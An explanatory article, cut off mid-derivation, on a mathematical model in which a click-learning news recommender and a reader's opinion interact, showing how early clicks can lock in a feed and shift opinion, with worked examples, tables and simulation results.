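# How Recommenders That Learn from Clicks Can Lock In an Early Majority and Polarise Opinion

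## What is a recommender that learns from clicks, and what does it mean to polarise opinion?

A recommender is a program that chooses which items to show a user. News aggregators, video sites, shops and social networks all use one because they hold far more material than any visitor could look through. Many recommenders learn by recording whether the user clicks on what they show and using that record to choose what to show next. When the items are news stories or opinion pieces, reading them may also change what people think, and so what they click on later. Mathematicians, computer scientists and social scientists have asked whether this feedback can push people towards more extreme opinions, and whether a little luck at the start can give one side of an argument a lasting lead.

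### Learning from clicks

Suppose a city plans to charge people for driving into its centre. A news app has some articles in favour of the charge and some against it. Each time a reader opens the app, the recommender puts one headline at the top of the screen, and the reader either taps on it or scrolls past. An article's position is the side it takes, which mathematical models code as +1 or −1.

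The company behind the app wants engaged readers, meaning attentive ones who are likely to come back. Nobody can observe engagement directly, so the company uses clicks as a proxy. A click is easy to record, arrives within seconds, and belongs to one particular item, so the program can divide the clicks on a position by the number of times it showed that position to get a click-through rate. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) applied this to the choice of stories for Yahoo's front page. An article scored 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so its expected score was its click-through rate. They wanted a fast signal because news stories go stale quickly and many visitors arrive with no reading history. On a dataset of more than 33 million recorded events, their method, which also used information about each reader, gained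 12.5% more clicks than a standard method that did not.

Clicks are a crude measure. A click from a reader who opens an article to be annoyed by it counts as much as one from a reader who agrees with it. People also click on many things they would not call important. Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, complained in The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that gossip gets clicks while a distant war that citizens ought to know about gets few.

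With two positions to choose from, the recommender faces a two-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website as a first example. In each round, the algorithm picks an arm (here, a headline) and collects a reward (a click or nothing). It learns nothing about the arm it did not pick, so if the app shows an article in favour of the charge, it cannot find out whether the reader would have clicked on one against it.

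That gap in the records means the recommender has to balance exploitation against exploration. Suppose the reader has clicked on six of ten articles for the charge and four of ten against. Exploitation means acting on this and showing more articles in favour. But with so few showings, a reader who is indifferent, and would click on half of either kind in the long run, will still produce a difference of two or more clicks in either direction about half the time. So the recommender also needs exploration, which means occasionally showing the position that looks worse to find out whether it really is. Each such showing risks losing a click now for the sake of better choices later.

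The simplest way to mix the two is to choose between them at random. The exploration rate, written ε (epsilon), is the probability that the recommender shows the position that currently looks worse. At ε = 0.05, this happens once in twenty showings on average. At ε = 0.5, the recommender is equally likely to show either position, so clicks don't affect what it shows. (Li and colleagues instead define ε as the probability of picking an option at random. With two options, a random pick lands on the better-looking one half the time.) They point out that under this kind of rule the algorithm tries every option infinitely often in the long run, so its estimates settle on the true values. This assumes that each option's true value doesn't change.

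### Confirmation bias, filter bubbles and echo chambers

Readers do not click at random either. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, describe confirmation bias as an unintentional tendency to acquire and process evidence that confirms what one already believes. A recommender can detect only part of this bias, namely that people click more on items that agree with their opinion. A supporter of the congestion charge taps on "Traffic falls by a fifth" and scrolls past "Shopkeepers fear ruin". The click record does not show whether that supporter would also have read the second article less fairly.

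Two popular terms describe what might happen when people's clicks are biased and a program learns from them. The older term is "echo chamber". Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, traces its use for online life to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 2001. That year, in *Republic.com*, Sunstein warned of a "Daily Me", a personal newspaper in which people would meet only the opinions they already held. He borrowed the phrase from Nicholas Negroponte, who had used it with enthusiasm in 1995 for a newspaper fitted to its reader's interests. Sunstein worried mainly about people doing the filtering for themselves.

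Pariser shifted the concern from people to programs. He coined the term "filter bubble" in a talk on 3 June 2010, according to Word Spy's entry for it, and his book of the same name followed in 2011. The book opens with two friends, educated, white, left-leaning women from the American Northeast, who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One saw investment information and the other news. In an interview with The Marginalian, Pariser described the bubble as "populated by the things that most compel you to click".

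Bruns complains that neither Sunstein nor Pariser clearly defined "echo chamber" or "filter bubble", and later writers have defined them in conflicting ways. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* defines a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. Bruns instead says that people in an echo chamber prefer to connect with each other, while people in a filter bubble prefer to talk to each other. Studies that disagree about whether filter bubbles exist may therefore have looked for different things. Bruns thinks there is scant evidence for either, so the terms are best treated as names for suspected effects.

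*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses "filter bubble" to mean the system's selection of a narrow range of items, and "echo chamber" to mean the growth or decline of a user's interest in something through repeated exposure to it. To study echo chambers alone, it considers a recommender with only one item to offer. Because that recommender always shows the same item, any drift in the user's interest must come from the user's own reactions.

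Under these definitions, a filter bubble and an echo chamber can each occur without the other. A reader with fixed views on the congestion charge could see only articles in favour of it, which would be a filter bubble without an echo chamber. Conversely, another reader could see both sides equally and still gradually come to favour one more strongly. People worry about the case where each effect strengthens the other.

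### Three things called polarisation

"Polarisation" is an even looser term. In *Understanding Polarization* (2022), Bramson and colleagues separate nine phenomena that go by the name. Three distinctions are enough to follow the argument about recommenders.

Extremisation happens when one person's opinion, scored from −1 (wholly against the charge) to +1 (wholly in favour), moves further from zero. A resident who goes from mild approval at 0.2 to firm approval at 0.7 has extremised, regardless of the neighbours' opinions. Confusingly, the best-known research on this uses the term "group polarization". Sunstein explains in *Fragmentation and Cybercascades* that this refers to the finding that people who deliberate together tend to end up at a more extreme point in the direction they already leaned. Such a group can shift together without dividing. It also shifts through discussion, which a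 lone reader with a news app does not have.

In a population split, people's opinions separate into two opposed groups. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) puts polarisation at its minimum whenever everybody holds the same opinion, however extreme. If the whole city moved from 0.1 to 0.9, every resident would have become more extreme, but the population would be no more split than before.

Measuring a split takes care because opinions can be widely scattered without forming two camps. The table covers five imaginary cities. The average distance from zero measures how extreme individual opinions are. The standard deviation measures how spread out they are, and on this scale it runs from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (half the city at each end).

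| Opinions in the city | Average distance from zero | Standard deviation | Two camps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at +0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | No |
| Everyone at +0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| Spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | No |
| Half at −0.5, half at +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Average extremity and standard deviation can both miss a split, as the third and fourth rows show. If the evenly spread city turned into the city with camps at −0.5 and +0.5, its residents would be no more extreme on average and the standard deviation would fall. Researchers therefore also look for bimodality, meaning two separate peaks in the distribution of opinions. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) quotes Bramson and colleagues, who think it is probably the most common measure in the political literature.

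Affective polarisation is hostility between political camps. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* (Druckman, Green and Iyengar, 2023) describes it in the United States as supporters of each party increasingly disliking and distrusting those of the other. Researchers measure it with different questions from those they use to measure opinions. The review *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) lists "feeling thermometers", on which respondents rate how warm they feel towards a group, and questions about how willing people are to mix with the other side. According to the Reuters Institute, disagreement over political issues has declined in many countries over the long run, yet hostility has risen in some of them.

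These differences limit what each piece of evidence can prove. A model of a single reader can show extremisation but not a split, which needs at least two readers. A model that represents each person only by a number for their opinion on road charges cannot show hostility, however extreme the numbers become, because it leaves out how people feel about each other. If an experiment asks people only how warmly they feel towards their opponents and finds no change, their views on the charge may still have moved.

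### A majority of what?

Rossi and colleagues use "majority" to mean that one position makes up most of the recommendations that one user receives. Such a recommendation majority can differ from the majority opinion in the population. In a city where seven in ten residents support the charge, a reader whose clicks have put the case against it ahead, and kept it there, will still see that case in about 95% of the articles if the exploration rate is 0.05.

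How much the two kinds of majority differ depends on whose clicks the program adds together. A personalised recommender keeps separate counts for each user, so a thousand readers have a thousand feeds. Five hundred of these might lean one way and five hundred the other, with no overall majority. A pooled recommender keeps one count for everybody, so the same position leads in every feed. But it leads only because it has drawn more clicks per showing. Readers who dislike it may click less, or may have left the app, so a poll of the city could show a majority against it.

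### The puzzle

Nothing in the code of the news app's recommender favours either side of the congestion charge, and its rule is to follow the clicks. But a reader who sees mostly articles in favour may come round to the charge, and will then click on such articles more often. The records will then correctly show that this reader prefers them. The basic theory of bandits assumes that each option is like a slot machine, which pays out at the same rate however often somebody plays it. A reader's click-through rate can change with what the reader is shown, so the recommender is partly measuring the effect of its own earlier choices. If the first few headlines had opposed the charge, the same program might have gathered equally accurate evidence that the same person preferred that side. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) counts the model that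 Rossi, Polderman and Frasca built among the first to treat recommender and opinion as one closed loop. Their model reduces this situation to a single reader, two positions and a handful of counters.

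## How does the two-position model work?

At each step in the model, the recommender shows the reader one headline. After the reader clicks or scrolls past, their opinion shifts a little and the recommender updates its records before showing the next headline. Rossi and colleagues first described the model in a 2018 preprint, then published it in a journal as *The Closed Loop Between Opinion Formation and Personalized Recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2022).

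Five numbers describe the system at any moment: the reader's opinion, how often the recommender has shown each of the two positions, and how often the reader has clicked on each. The recommender has access only to the four counts, so it has to work out from them which position will do better.

### How the opinion changes

The reader starts with a prejudice, which is simply the opinion they held before the first headline. It never changes, and it keeps pulling on later opinions. After each headline, the rule is:

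new opinion = α × prejudice + β × current opinion + γ × position shown

The weights α, β and γ cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the new opinion is a weighted average that stays between −1 and +1. A large α describes someone who holds on to their original view, a large β someone whose opinion changes slowly, and a large γ someone who is easily influenced by the latest headline.

Take a resident who mildly favours the congestion charge, with a prejudice of 0.30, and use weights from one of the authors' own illustrations: α = 0.15, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.15. A headline in favour of the charge raises the opinion to 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. A headline against it lowers the opinion to 0.105. The hostile headline has almost twice the effect, a shift of 0.195 against 0.105. Rearranging the rule shows why:

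change in opinion = α × (prejudice − current opinion) + γ × (position shown − current opinion)

A user's prejudice pulls their opinion back to where it began, and a headline pulls it towards one end of the scale, −1 or +1. Both pulls grow with distance. A mild supporter is further from −1 than from +1, so a headline at −1 pulls their opinion harder than one at +1.

Rossi and colleagues adapted this rule from one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 for groups of people who influence each other. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* describes an earlier model in which each person moved to a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions and, under mild conditions, the whole group came to agree. Friedkin and Johnsen added the attachment to one's initial opinion, and a good deal of experimental data supports their version. But those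 experiments studied people influencing each other. Rossi and colleagues replace the group with a stream of headlines, and the older experiments cannot show whether headlines work in the same way.

### How the reader decides whether to click

Confirmation bias enters through the second equation:

probability of a click = 1/2 + 1/2 × opinion × position

At an opinion of 0.30, the reader clicks on a headline for the charge with probability 0.65 and on one against it with probability 0.35. A reader with no leaning clicks on half the headlines of each kind. A total supporter clicks on every headline for the charge and none against it.

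The formula for the chance of a click had to meet four conditions: the reader clicks at least as often on the side they lean towards, a closer match between opinion and position never makes a click less likely, the two sides are mirror images, and a perfect match makes a click certain. Many curves meet these conditions. The model uses a straight line, which Pranav Dandekar and colleagues had already used in 2013 to define a biased user.

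Under this straight-line formula, the two click probabilities always add up to 1, so the model leaves out readers who are bored by the whole subject or keen to read everything about it. A strong opinion also always shows up clearly in the clicks, which rules out readers who open articles hostile to their views in order to be annoyed by them.

The click formula may not hold on real platforms. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, and found that people had not clicked on around 75% of the links they forwarded. They did this more often with extreme political content and with content that matched their own politics, which the formula treats as the most likely to be clicked. Sharing is a different act from clicking, so the finding doesn't refute the formula, but a program that counted only clicks would miss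 a lot of partisan enthusiasm.

### How the recommender chooses

The recommender first shows each position once, in random order. After that, it compares the two positions' click rates, meaning the proportion of each position's showings that led to a click. It shows the position with the higher rate with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. If the rates are equal, it shows each with probability one half.

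Suppose the recommender has shown seven articles for the charge, which got four clicks, and three articles against it, which got two. The articles for the charge have more clicks, but a smaller proportion of them were clicked (0.57 compared with 0.67). At ε = 0.05, the next headline will therefore oppose the charge with probability 0.95.

Rossi and colleagues based this rule on earlier work on bandits whose payoffs drift over time, and chose it because it is simple and can handle changing click probabilities. However, the rule does not discount old clicks, so a click from the first day counts as much as one from yesterday, even if the reader has since changed their mind. The researchers assume that the app always has an article available for each position, and that software can identify which side an article takes.

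### The first two headlines by hand

The table covers the two opening headlines for the same reader, whose prejudice is 0.30. The recommender shows one headline for each position, so a position leads after these two only if the reader clicked on its headline and not on the other.

| | For the charge (+1) first | Against it (−1) first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of clicking on the first headline | 0.65 | 0.35 |
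| Opinion after the first headline | 0.405 | 0.105 |
| Probability of clicking on the second headline | 0.2975 | 0.5525 |
| Opinion after the second headline | 0.1785 | 0.2685 |
| Probability that +1 leads | 0.457 | 0.359 |
| Probability that −1 leads | 0.104 | 0.157 |
| Probability of a tie | 0.439 | 0.484 |

In the left-hand column, for example, +1 takes the lead if the reader clicks on the first headline and ignores the second, which has probability 0.65 × 0.7025 = 0.457. For −1 to lead, the reader must ignore the first and click on the second, which has probability 0.35 × 0.2975 = 0.104.

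The two orders are equally likely, so on average +1 leads with probability about 0.41 and −1 with probability about 0.13. They tie with probability about 0.46, when the reader clicks on both headlines or on neither. The third headline therefore favours the charge with probability 0.95 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.62.

The order of the headlines matters even at this stage, because the first changes how likely the reader is to click on the second. A reader new to the app would click on a headline supporting the charge with probability 0.65. After one headline against the charge, that probability falls to 0.5525.

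The reader still leans towards the charge after two headlines, whichever came first, so in about one run in eight the recommender favours the side the reader likes less. The recommender is working as designed when this happens, because it has recorded one click on that side and none on the other. The next two headlines will then both oppose the charge about nine times in ten, which is enough to push the reader's opinion below zero. The opinion may or may not stay there in the long run.

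### Do headlines persuade people who scroll past them?

The rule for opinions does not include clicks, so a headline moves the reader's opinion by the same amount whether or not they open the article. Rossi and colleagues defend this with Shelly Chaiken's 1987 heuristic model of persuasion, which holds that people often change their minds after superficial judgements based on very little information.

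Headlines are most of what people take in. *Scrolling headlines and clicking stories* (2025), which tracked 1,051 participants on a replica newsfeed, starts from the point that more people report scrolling through headlines than reading stories. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on training people to spot clickbait, reports that only 40% of news readers go beyond the headline. It adds that a misleading headline on an opinion article can affect a reader's judgement even when the headline does not match the article.

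Some evidence also suggests that headlines alone can affect readers' judgments. *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility* paired people's faces with headlines and asked participants how much they liked each person. Ratings began at neutral, fell after negative headlines and rose after positive ones, and the credibility of the news source made no difference. The negative headlines had about twice the effect of the positive ones (−1.52 against +0.78). The model uses the same γ for both sides, so it will understate the influence of the charge's opponents if they write the more alarming headlines.

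The best test on opinions closer to politics concerns COVID-19 vaccines. According to MIT Sloan, researchers combined survey responses with language-processing tools to predict the persuasive power of every vaccine-related headline that more than 100 people viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the American rollout. Posts with false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota. This supports the idea that an article can influence people who don't open it. But people in surveys look at what researchers show them, while somebody scrolling through a feed may not notice a headline at all. None of these experiments measured how much this inattention reduces the influence.

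### Do people absorb what they disagree with?

The opinion rule also leaves out bias in how readers process evidence, so the model includes confirmation bias only in how they choose it. A supporter of the charge gives a headline opposing it the same weight γ as one supporting it, without discounting the opposing headline or reacting against it.

An experiment on climate change gives some support to the idea that opposing material can persuade people, at least when they read it. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 1,000 climate sceptics each read either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or a control article, and 935 remained in the final sample. On average, the climate articles moved them 0.072 standard deviations towards the view they had rejected, on an index of beliefs, policy support, actions and donations. Most of this shift came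 from beliefs about how urgent the problem is, which moved by 0.230 standard deviations.

The measured effect sizes fit the worked example less well. In a population spread evenly from −1 to +1, the standard deviation is 0.58, so one hostile headline moves the example's reader by about a third of a standard deviation. The sceptics moved by less than that on every measure given here, and they had read a whole article. The example's weights are therefore best treated as illustrative. Smaller values of α and γ in the same ratio would slow the change in opinion, but a given mix of headlines would still bring the reader to the same average opinion in the end. That average depends on how strongly headlines pull compared with prejudice, which a single before-and-after experiment does not measure. In slides for a 2022 talk, Rossi and colleagues call the model "conceptual" and hard to validate, partly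 because good data on the whole feedback loop are scarce.

### Is the headline assumption conservative?

The assumption that every headline counts can look conservative, meaning it should not exaggerate the polarising effect, and there is a good argument for this view. A reader who absorbs everything on the screen filters nothing out, so any slant in what they absorb must come from the recommender's selection. If only clicked articles counted, the reader would also skip much of the opposing case, which would probably increase polarisation.

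*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a later model that keeps the same three weights but lets an article influence a reader's opinion only if the reader clicks on it. If the reader doesn't click, the new opinion is an average of the current opinion and the original one. These two are equal at the first step, so ignoring an article at that step leaves the reader's opinion unchanged.

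The comparison below combines their rule with the click probabilities above to give the average change in opinion, after a single headline, for the reader who starts at 0.30.

| Headlines in the feed | Every headline counts | Only clicked articles count |
|---|---|---|
| Half for the charge, half against | −0.045 | 0 |
| 95% for | +0.090 | +0.061 |
| 95% against | −0.180 | −0.061 |

When a supporter of one position sees an even mix of headlines, the opposing ones pull their opinion towards the middle if every headline affects it. This pull disappears if only clicked articles affect their opinion. The supporter clicks on opposing articles less often, which under this click formula exactly offsets the larger effect of each one, whatever the starting opinion.

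The recommender has more influence when every headline counts than when clicks are required. Switching from an even mix to a feed that is 95% in favour adds 0.135 to the average change in the first case and only 0.061 in the second. The gap is widest for a feed that opposes the reader's prejudice, which pulls three times as strongly when every headline counts. This matters most for an early fluke, because a run of lucky clicks has to move the reader to the other side before their clicks will support that side.

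Reading an article should arguably count for more than glancing at its headline. If it moved the reader twice as far, the last column would become 0, +0.12 and −0.12. The friendly feed would then pull harder than it does under the headline assumption, but the hostile feed would still pull less than it does under that assumption. The headline assumption is therefore conservative about how far readers entrench themselves in their own views, but it overstates how easily a recommender can move them away from those views.

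If every headline affects opinion, clicked or not, readers also have less power to protect themselves. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, someone who gradually stops clicking drifts back to their original opinion. Here, the headlines would still influence a reader who stopped opening the articles. Never clicking at all would still help somewhat, because both click proportions would stay tied at zero and the recommender would keep choosing at random.

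### Two extremes with nothing between them

Every headline in the model is at one end of the scale or the other. To justify this, Rossi and colleagues cite research by the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer on how newspapers slant their coverage to suit their audiences. This research is a good reason to expect slanted articles, but not to rule out balanced ones. The model cannot represent an article that supports the charge with reservations.

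A supportive headline always has the value +1, so it is more extreme than any supporter short of total conviction, and it pulls the reader's opinion towards the extreme. With the example's weights, an endless run of such headlines would move the opinion from 0.30 to 0.65, halfway between the prejudice and the end of the scale. If the app could show articles at 0.30 instead, the same rule would keep the reader at 0.30, however one-sided the feed. Part of the movement towards the extreme therefore comes from which articles are available, and would occur even if the recommender learned nothing and kept showing the same position.

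Other models allow content at more than two positions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* spaces its content evenly along the scale and makes each item's influence depend on how long the user watches it.

### One reader and no friends

The last simplification is to treat the reader in isolation, so nobody else's clicks affect the recommendations and nobody else's arguments affect the reader's opinion. Rossi and colleagues chose this to isolate the loop between one person and one program, and they acknowledge the limitation. Real recommenders use the behaviour of similar users to predict what someone will click on, and people also hear about road charges from family and colleagues. The researchers cite a study of Facebook in which users' social connections did more than the ranking algorithm to filter the political content they saw.

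The restriction to one reader is less limiting than it looks when the recommender is fully personalised. If a thousand readers have separate counts and never talk to each other, they are equivalent to a thousand independent runs of the one-reader model, so the simulations can represent such a population. Once readers share a count or discuss their opinions, the runs are no longer independent, and one person's chance clicks can change what somebody else reads.

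## Why can the first few clicks decide which position wins?

After the unlucky start, in which the reader clicks only on the headline against the congestion charge, −1 has a click rate of 1 and +1 has a click rate of 0, which is the largest possible gap.

This lead is also hard to lose, because any click rate above zero is higher than a click rate of zero. −1 stays ahead until the recommender shows +1 again and the reader clicks on it. Even if the reader ignored the next fifty hostile headlines, the recommender would still pick −1 with probability 0.95. Each of those headlines would also move the reader's opinion. The table shows the effect of an unbroken run of hostile headlines on the reader when the hostile headline came first. It uses the same weights as before (α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15) and an exploration rate of 0.05.

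| Further headlines against the charge | Opinion | Probability of clicking on +1 | Probability of clicking on −1 | Chance of an unbroken run this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.37 | – |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 20 | −0.35 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

After ten more hostile headlines, the reader clicks on them about twice as often as on friendly ones, almost exactly the reverse of their initial preference. There is a 60% chance that the recommender has not shown +1 in that time.

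When the recommender finally shows +1 again, the reader's opinion has moved from 0.30 to −0.33, so the probability of a click has fallen from 0.65 to 0.33. Even a click would probably not be enough for +1 to overtake −1, because it would raise the click rate for +1 only to one in two, while the rate for −1 after ten more showings would be a little over 0.6 on average.

### A fast reader and a slow check

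If the reader's opinion stayed at 0.30, the recommender could easily recover from the lucky first click. The reader would click on 35% of the hostile headlines, so after ten more showings the average click rate for −1 would fall to 0.41. Each time the recommender tried +1, it would have a 65% chance of a click, and the first click would usually put +1 ahead. That click would take about 31 headlines to arrive on average. The company would lose a few clicks before the effect of the early fluke faded.

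This correction doesn't work for the changing reader, because the reader's opinion adjusts faster than the recommender tests the trailing position. With each headline, the opinion keeps a fraction β of its distance from the value the current feed is moving it toward, so it adjusts over roughly 1/(1 − β) headlines. With β = 0.70, that is 3.3 headlines. The recommender tries the trailing position once every 1/ε headlines on average, which is 20. The opinion has therefore almost finished adjusting to the current feed before the recommender tries the alternative.

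The check is more likely to work for a reader whose opinion changes slowly. If β is 0.98 and the other two weights are 0.01 each, the opinion adjusts over 50 headlines instead of 3.3. After twenty hostile headlines in a row, this reader would still be at about +0.08. A friendly headline would still be slightly more likely than not to get a click, and several more trials would follow before the opinion had moved most of the way. By the equations, slow readers should therefore fall into the wrong feed less often. They can still get stuck in it, because once their opinion has crossed over, the feed can hold it there as well as it holds a fast reader's.

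Early clicks matter so much partly because each click changes a position's click rate less as headlines accumulate. A single click on the second headline can move the rate from 0 to 1, but by the thousandth headline, one more click on the leading position moves its rate by less than a thousandth. Something similar happens to content creators. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe how recommenders promote creators whose material gets early engagement, which makes it harder for newcomers to attract attention. They add that this advantage helps to explain why some people pay click farms or use bots to fake early engagement.

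### Two feeds that each prove themselves right

Suppose that −1 stays ahead for good. The recommender then shows −1 in 95% of cases and +1 in 5%, so the average position shown is −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90. In general, it is −(1 − 2ε) when −1 leads and +(1 − 2ε) when +1 leads. The reader's opinion comes to rest, on average, where the pull of the prejudice and the pull of the headlines cancel out:

α × (prejudice − opinion) + γ × (average position shown − opinion) = 0

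Solving this for the opinion gives the formula that Rossi and colleagues derive for the long run:

long-run mean opinion = (α × prejudice ± γ × (1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

The plus sign applies when +1 leads and the minus sign when −1 leads. For the reader in the example, the two results are:

- +1 leads: (0.045 + 0.135) / 0.30 = +0.60
- −1 leads: (0.045 − 0.135) / 0.30 = −0.30

The same person, with the same prejudice and the same app, can therefore end up firmly supporting the charge or mildly opposing it. The two outcomes are 0.90 apart whatever the prejudice, because subtracting one formula from the other cancels it out.

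Each outcome also produces the clicks that sustain it. In the model, a reader's chance of clicking on a +1 headline minus the chance of clicking on a −1 headline equals the reader's opinion. At an opinion of +0.60, the reader clicks on 80% of +1 headlines and 20% of −1 headlines, which justifies recommending +1 more often. At −0.30, the figures are 35% and 65%, which justifies favouring −1. This is lock-in, meaning that a majority of recommendations for one position sustains itself even though a majority for the other could have done so too.

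The two outcomes are not equally good for the company. The overall click-through rate is:

- +1 leads: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77
- −1 leads: 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.635

The unlucky start therefore reduces clicks by 135 per thousand headlines for as long as its effect lasts. A recommender can settle on the feed that gets fewer clicks even though it was built to maximise them.

The company could not detect this from its records. A feed chosen by coin flips would get clicks on half its headlines, so a click rate of 63.5% looks like a success. The occasional trials of +1 also seem to confirm the program's choice, since the reader clicks on only about a third of them. The company would need to know how often the reader would click on friendly headlines after seeing many of them, which a single trial cannot measure.

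Starting from −0.30, only two friendly headlines in a row would bring the opinion up to +0.18, and the reader would again prefer articles in favour. But in this feed, the chance that both headlines in any given pair are friendly is only 1 in 400. Even then, −1 still has the higher click rate, so the recommender goes back to hostile headlines and the opinion falls again.

Rossi and colleagues chose not to calculate the average opinion across every possible run, partly because the runs fall into two distinct groups and the average would describe neither. In the example, if half the runs settled at +0.60 and half at −0.30, the average would be +0.15, which is also the long-run opinion of a reader whose recommender flips a coin. Somebody who looked only at the average would conclude that learning from clicks had made no difference.

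### When the reader's prejudice settles the matter

Some readers are too firmly committed for a lucky click to change the outcome. For example, a reader might have a prejudice of 0.60 and give more weight to it (α = 0.20) and less to the headlines (γ = 0.10). If −1 leads, the reader's long-run opinion is (0.12 − 0.09) / 0.30, or +0.10. The reader still slightly prefers friendly headlines, even though 95% of those shown are hostile. The click rate for +1 will therefore eventually overtake the rate for −1, and the feed will switch to showing mostly +1 headlines.

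So for −1 to keep its lead, the long-run opinion it produces has to be negative. Setting the formula below zero gives:

prejudice < (γ/α) × (1 − 2ε)

By the same reasoning, +1 can keep its lead only if the prejudice is above −(γ/α) × (1 − 2ε). Either position can keep a lead if the prejudice is between these two limits, but outside them only the position on the same side as the prejudice can.

With the running example's weights, the limits are ±0.9, so almost any reader could end up on either side. With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, the limits are ±0.45. The table applies the formula to a few readers, all with ε = 0.05.

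| α | γ | Prejudice | Long-run opinion if +1 leads | Long-run opinion if −1 leads | Majorities that can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | +0.60 | −0.30 | Either |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 | Either |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 | Either |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.70 | +0.10 | +1 only |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | +0.93 | −0.27 | Either |

The last row is the oddest because its reader starts as a total supporter of the charge, yet is so easily influenced by headlines that the formula allows a stable feed of hostile ones. The limits determine whether a majority could survive once it existed, not how likely it is to form, and a total supporter's early clicks make it hard for a hostile majority to get started.

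β does not appear in the limits, because it affects only how fast the opinion responds. The exploration rate does appear: raising ε brings the limits closer together, until they meet at zero when the recommendations are purely random. That makes randomness an obvious remedy, although it costs clicks.

The limits are also less sharp than the formula implies. With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, a reader with a prejudice of 0.40 is within them. But if −1 leads, this reader's long-run opinion is only −0.03, so the two click rates differ by three percentage points. After 5,000 headlines, the recommender would have shown +1 about 250 times, and a click rate based on 250 showings can easily be off by three points by chance. Such a majority could survive in principle, but chance would often overturn it.

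### What happened in the simulations

Rossi and colleagues checked these formulas by simulating the model, starting with single runs of 1,000 headlines for the reader in the running example. In one run, +1 led and the opinion was always positive, often around 0.65. The predicted average is slightly lower, at 0.60, because it includes the few steps after each hostile headline when the opinion is lower. In another run with the same settings, −1 won.

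A third run started with mostly hostile headlines but finished with mostly friendly ones, so an early lead can be lost.

They then ran the model 1,000 times for each of 21 prejudices, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.1. The runs separated into two groups, and the average opinion in each group was close to the value given by its formula. For a second set, with α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, they extended the runs to 5,000 headlines and recorded how often each side won. The results matched the predicted limits of ±0.45 very well. Each side won some of the runs when the prejudice was between these limits, while a prejudice outside them determined which side won.

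To check that they had not just picked convenient weights, the researchers also tried 116 combinations of α, β and γ, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 headlines for each. Sixty-six formed a regular grid, and they drew the other fifty at random. For a reader with no prejudice, +1 won about half of the runs whatever the weights, because nothing in the model favours either side for such a reader and the winner depends only on chance.

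For a reader with a prejudice of 0.33, +1 won between half and all of the runs, depending on the weights. It won most often when the reader put a lot of weight on their prejudice and little on the headlines, and beyond a sharp boundary −1 never won. The formula for the limits predicts such a boundary. At a prejudice of 0.33 and ε = 0.05, a hostile majority can sustain itself only if the weight on the headlines, γ, is more than about 0.37 times the weight on the prejudice, α.

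At the other extreme, +1 won only about half the time, although the reader clearly leaned towards it at the start. If headlines influence the reader strongly enough compared with the prejudice, the reader's original view gives almost no protection against early clicks that favour the opposite position.

These simulations are good evidence that the formulas describe the model correctly, but weaker evidence about how long a majority lasts. The researchers classified each run in the second set by the average position shown over the whole run, so a run that changed sides early counts the same as one that never did. They show one example of a switch but do not report how many switches occurred. Every run also stops after 1,000 or 5,000 headlines, so only theory can address what would have happened next.

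### Is lock-in permanent?

The formulas do not explain why the first few clicks can decide which position wins, because Rossi and colleagues derived them only for runs in which the same position had led at every step since the two opening headlines. They showed that such a run is self-consistent, meaning that the leading position keeps earning the higher click rate, but they did not prove that it will stay in the lead. In the slides for their 2022 talk, they still listed justifying the assumptions of the analysis as an open problem.

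The condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a run changes sides a few times in its first hundred headlines and then stops switching. After that, the recommender shows the leading position 95% of the time, and the average over a very long period hardly depends on how the run began. The formulas for the long-run opinion and click-through rate therefore hold for any run that eventually stops switching. This leaves open whether runs do eventually stop.

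There is a good argument that they do, and it comes from the way the recommender calculates its click rates. It averages over the whole history, so each new click counts for less than the one before. After n showings of a position, the update is:

new click rate = old click rate + (1/n) × (latest result − old click rate)

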